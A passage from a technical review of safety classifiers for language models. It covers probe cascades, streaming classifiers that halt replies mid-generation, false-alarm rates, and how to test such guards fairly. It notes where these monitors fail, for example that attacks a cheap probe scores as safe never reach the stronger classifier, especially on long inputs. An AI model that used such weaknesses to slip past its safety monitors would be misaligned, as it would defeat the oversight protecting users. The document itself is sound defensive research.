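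Kramár and colleagues found that combining the rolling attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, and cost about one fiftieth as much. They give the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending more inputs to Flash than the best setting did raised the error. The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

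*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same concentration of errors in a guard that gives only a label. When the guard referred the less certain half of its cases elsewhere, its error rate was 5.5% on the remaining half, compared with 17.2% on all cases, which implies an error rate of about 29% on the referred half.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a simpler cascade with one threshold, where everything below it counts as safe. Its cost is

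C = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and f is the share of harmless inputs that reach the expensive one. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the expensive classifier and passes on 5% of inputs, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The weakness is that an attack the probe scores as safe never reaches the better classifier. A probe that misses long attacks would therefore weaken the whole cascade on long inputs, however good the language model behind it is.

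### Scoring text as the model writes it

A streaming classifier scores a reply while the model is still writing it, so the software can stop an unsafe reply early. The first one Anthropic described, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), estimates after each token whether the complete reply will be harmful. The software stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

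Stopping can't be undone, so the highest score so far determines the outcome. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier partly on that running maximum. Using it from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the parameters. They began with each token's own score and moved gradually to the maximum:

p = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

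The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a probe that reads all layers of the model and smooths its scores. During training, the probe averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens. In use, it applies an exponential moving average instead, which requires storing only one number.

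The amount of smoothing affects whether a single stray word can set off a false alarm. Suppose the text so far has scored −1 per token and the next token, a stray word, scores +4. An average over 16 tokens rises only to −0.69, while a moving average with α = 0.5 jumps to 1.5 and sets off a false alarm. If the +4 scores continue, the 16-token average crosses zero after four tokens, so it filters out stray words with only a very short delay. The Gemini study uses windows of similar length, but the attention weights inside them can give a single token most of the influence on the score.

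Streaming probes are also hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two replies might open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns harmful. If training gave every position equal weight, it would push the predicted probability of harm for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position by exp(z/τ), where z is the smoothed score and τ is a temperature. With τ = 1, a position that scores +3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. Scoring the opening as harmless then adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a safe reply adds a lot. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most.

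This probe was the first stage of a cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score gave the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which is less than 1% of the exchanges the probe sent to the classifier.

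Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system with a probe adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7% for the first system. Its refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first system, but an intermediate cascade without a probe had an even lower rate of 0.036%. The probe therefore seems to have mainly reduced computation. The 0.05% is a refusal rate rather than a false positive rate, because nobody labelled all the traffic by hand.

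### False alarms in streaming classifiers

Streaming classifiers have the same problem that arises when scoring a document in many chunks, because a single alarm stops the reply. *Kelp* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by training the classifier's predictions towards "safe" on the early tokens of a reply and towards the reply's label on the last ones.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a simpler rule, which flags a reply only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. If each safe token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, flagging replies after one alarm would flag 63% of safe replies with 1,000 tokens. Requiring two alarms in a row would lower that to about 0.1%. The actual improvement is probably much smaller, because neighbouring tokens often belong to the same suspicious phrase.

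He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, extend this idea by averaging the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens and, during training, penalising uneven scores in safe exchanges. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised the detection rate for harmful exchanges by 35.55% relative to strong streaming probes. However, the windows overlap, so one token with a very high score could raise all eight, and the rule doesn't strictly require eight separate pieces of evidence. The number of windows averaged also stays at eight as the text grows, so longer safe texts could still produce more false alarms.

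Some evidence suggests that streaming guards react more to words than to meaning. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked where the unsafe content began in 300 responses. Two guards trained on token labels tended to stop the responses before that point, which looks like a reaction to keywords. An early stop can therefore be a mistake even when the response later becomes unsafe.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem most clearly in *SentGuard*. They had guards check responses after every sentence, and counted a safe response as a false positive if the guard flagged it at any point. On their own test set, which includes the model's reasoning, several guards that scored extremely well on complete responses did badly under this stricter count.

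| Guard | F1 on complete responses | Safe responses flagged at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 95.3 | 45.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 95.4 | 45.2% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 91.8 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 95.8 | 7.4% |

Yu and colleagues trained their own guard on partial responses, and it flagged an average of 7.41% of safe responses across five test sets. Part of its advantage over the other guards may come from training on data similar to one of the tests. But the other guards' poor results show that accuracy on finished text is a bad predictor of how often a guard will interrupt a safe reply.

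*PGuard* (2026) combines token scores with a cascade, in which a second guard that reasons about the text reviews anything the token scores flag. This could reduce false alarms, but the user may have to wait for the second guard to decide.

### What a fair test should vary

A test should change one property of the input at a time. Adding neutral text around an unsafe passage changes both the length and the share of unsafe text. These four comparisons keep the effects apart:

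| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input, with different unsafe passages added as it grows | Share of unsafe text | Effect of length |
| Share of unsafe text | Length of the input | Dilution |
| Copies of one unsafe passage or several different passages | Length and share of unsafe text | Effect of repetition |
| Length of safe documents | Subject and threshold | Growth of false alarms |

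The test should include several input lengths between short and very long, because different rules fail at different lengths. The unsafe passage should also appear in different positions. Real manuals, textbooks and security reports would be harder and more useful safe documents to test than random encyclopedia text. Some safe documents should repeat headers, legal notices or log entries, since repeated harmless text could affect rules that count alarms.

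Each classifier should keep one threshold throughout, and the data used to set it should differ from the test data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows how badly a threshold can transfer in a guardrail for AI agents that compares texts for similarity. One threshold flagged none of 192 safe replies from either of two models, but when the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's safe replies and 35.9% of the other's.

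The false positive rate should be measured on whole documents. If a classifier raises no alarms in N independent safe samples, its true rate is probably below 3/N. Confirming a rate of 0.016% per chunk would therefore take about 19,000 independent chunks without an alarm, while confirming 1% per document would take about 300 complete documents without one. The per-document result also already accounts for the similarity between chunks of the same document.
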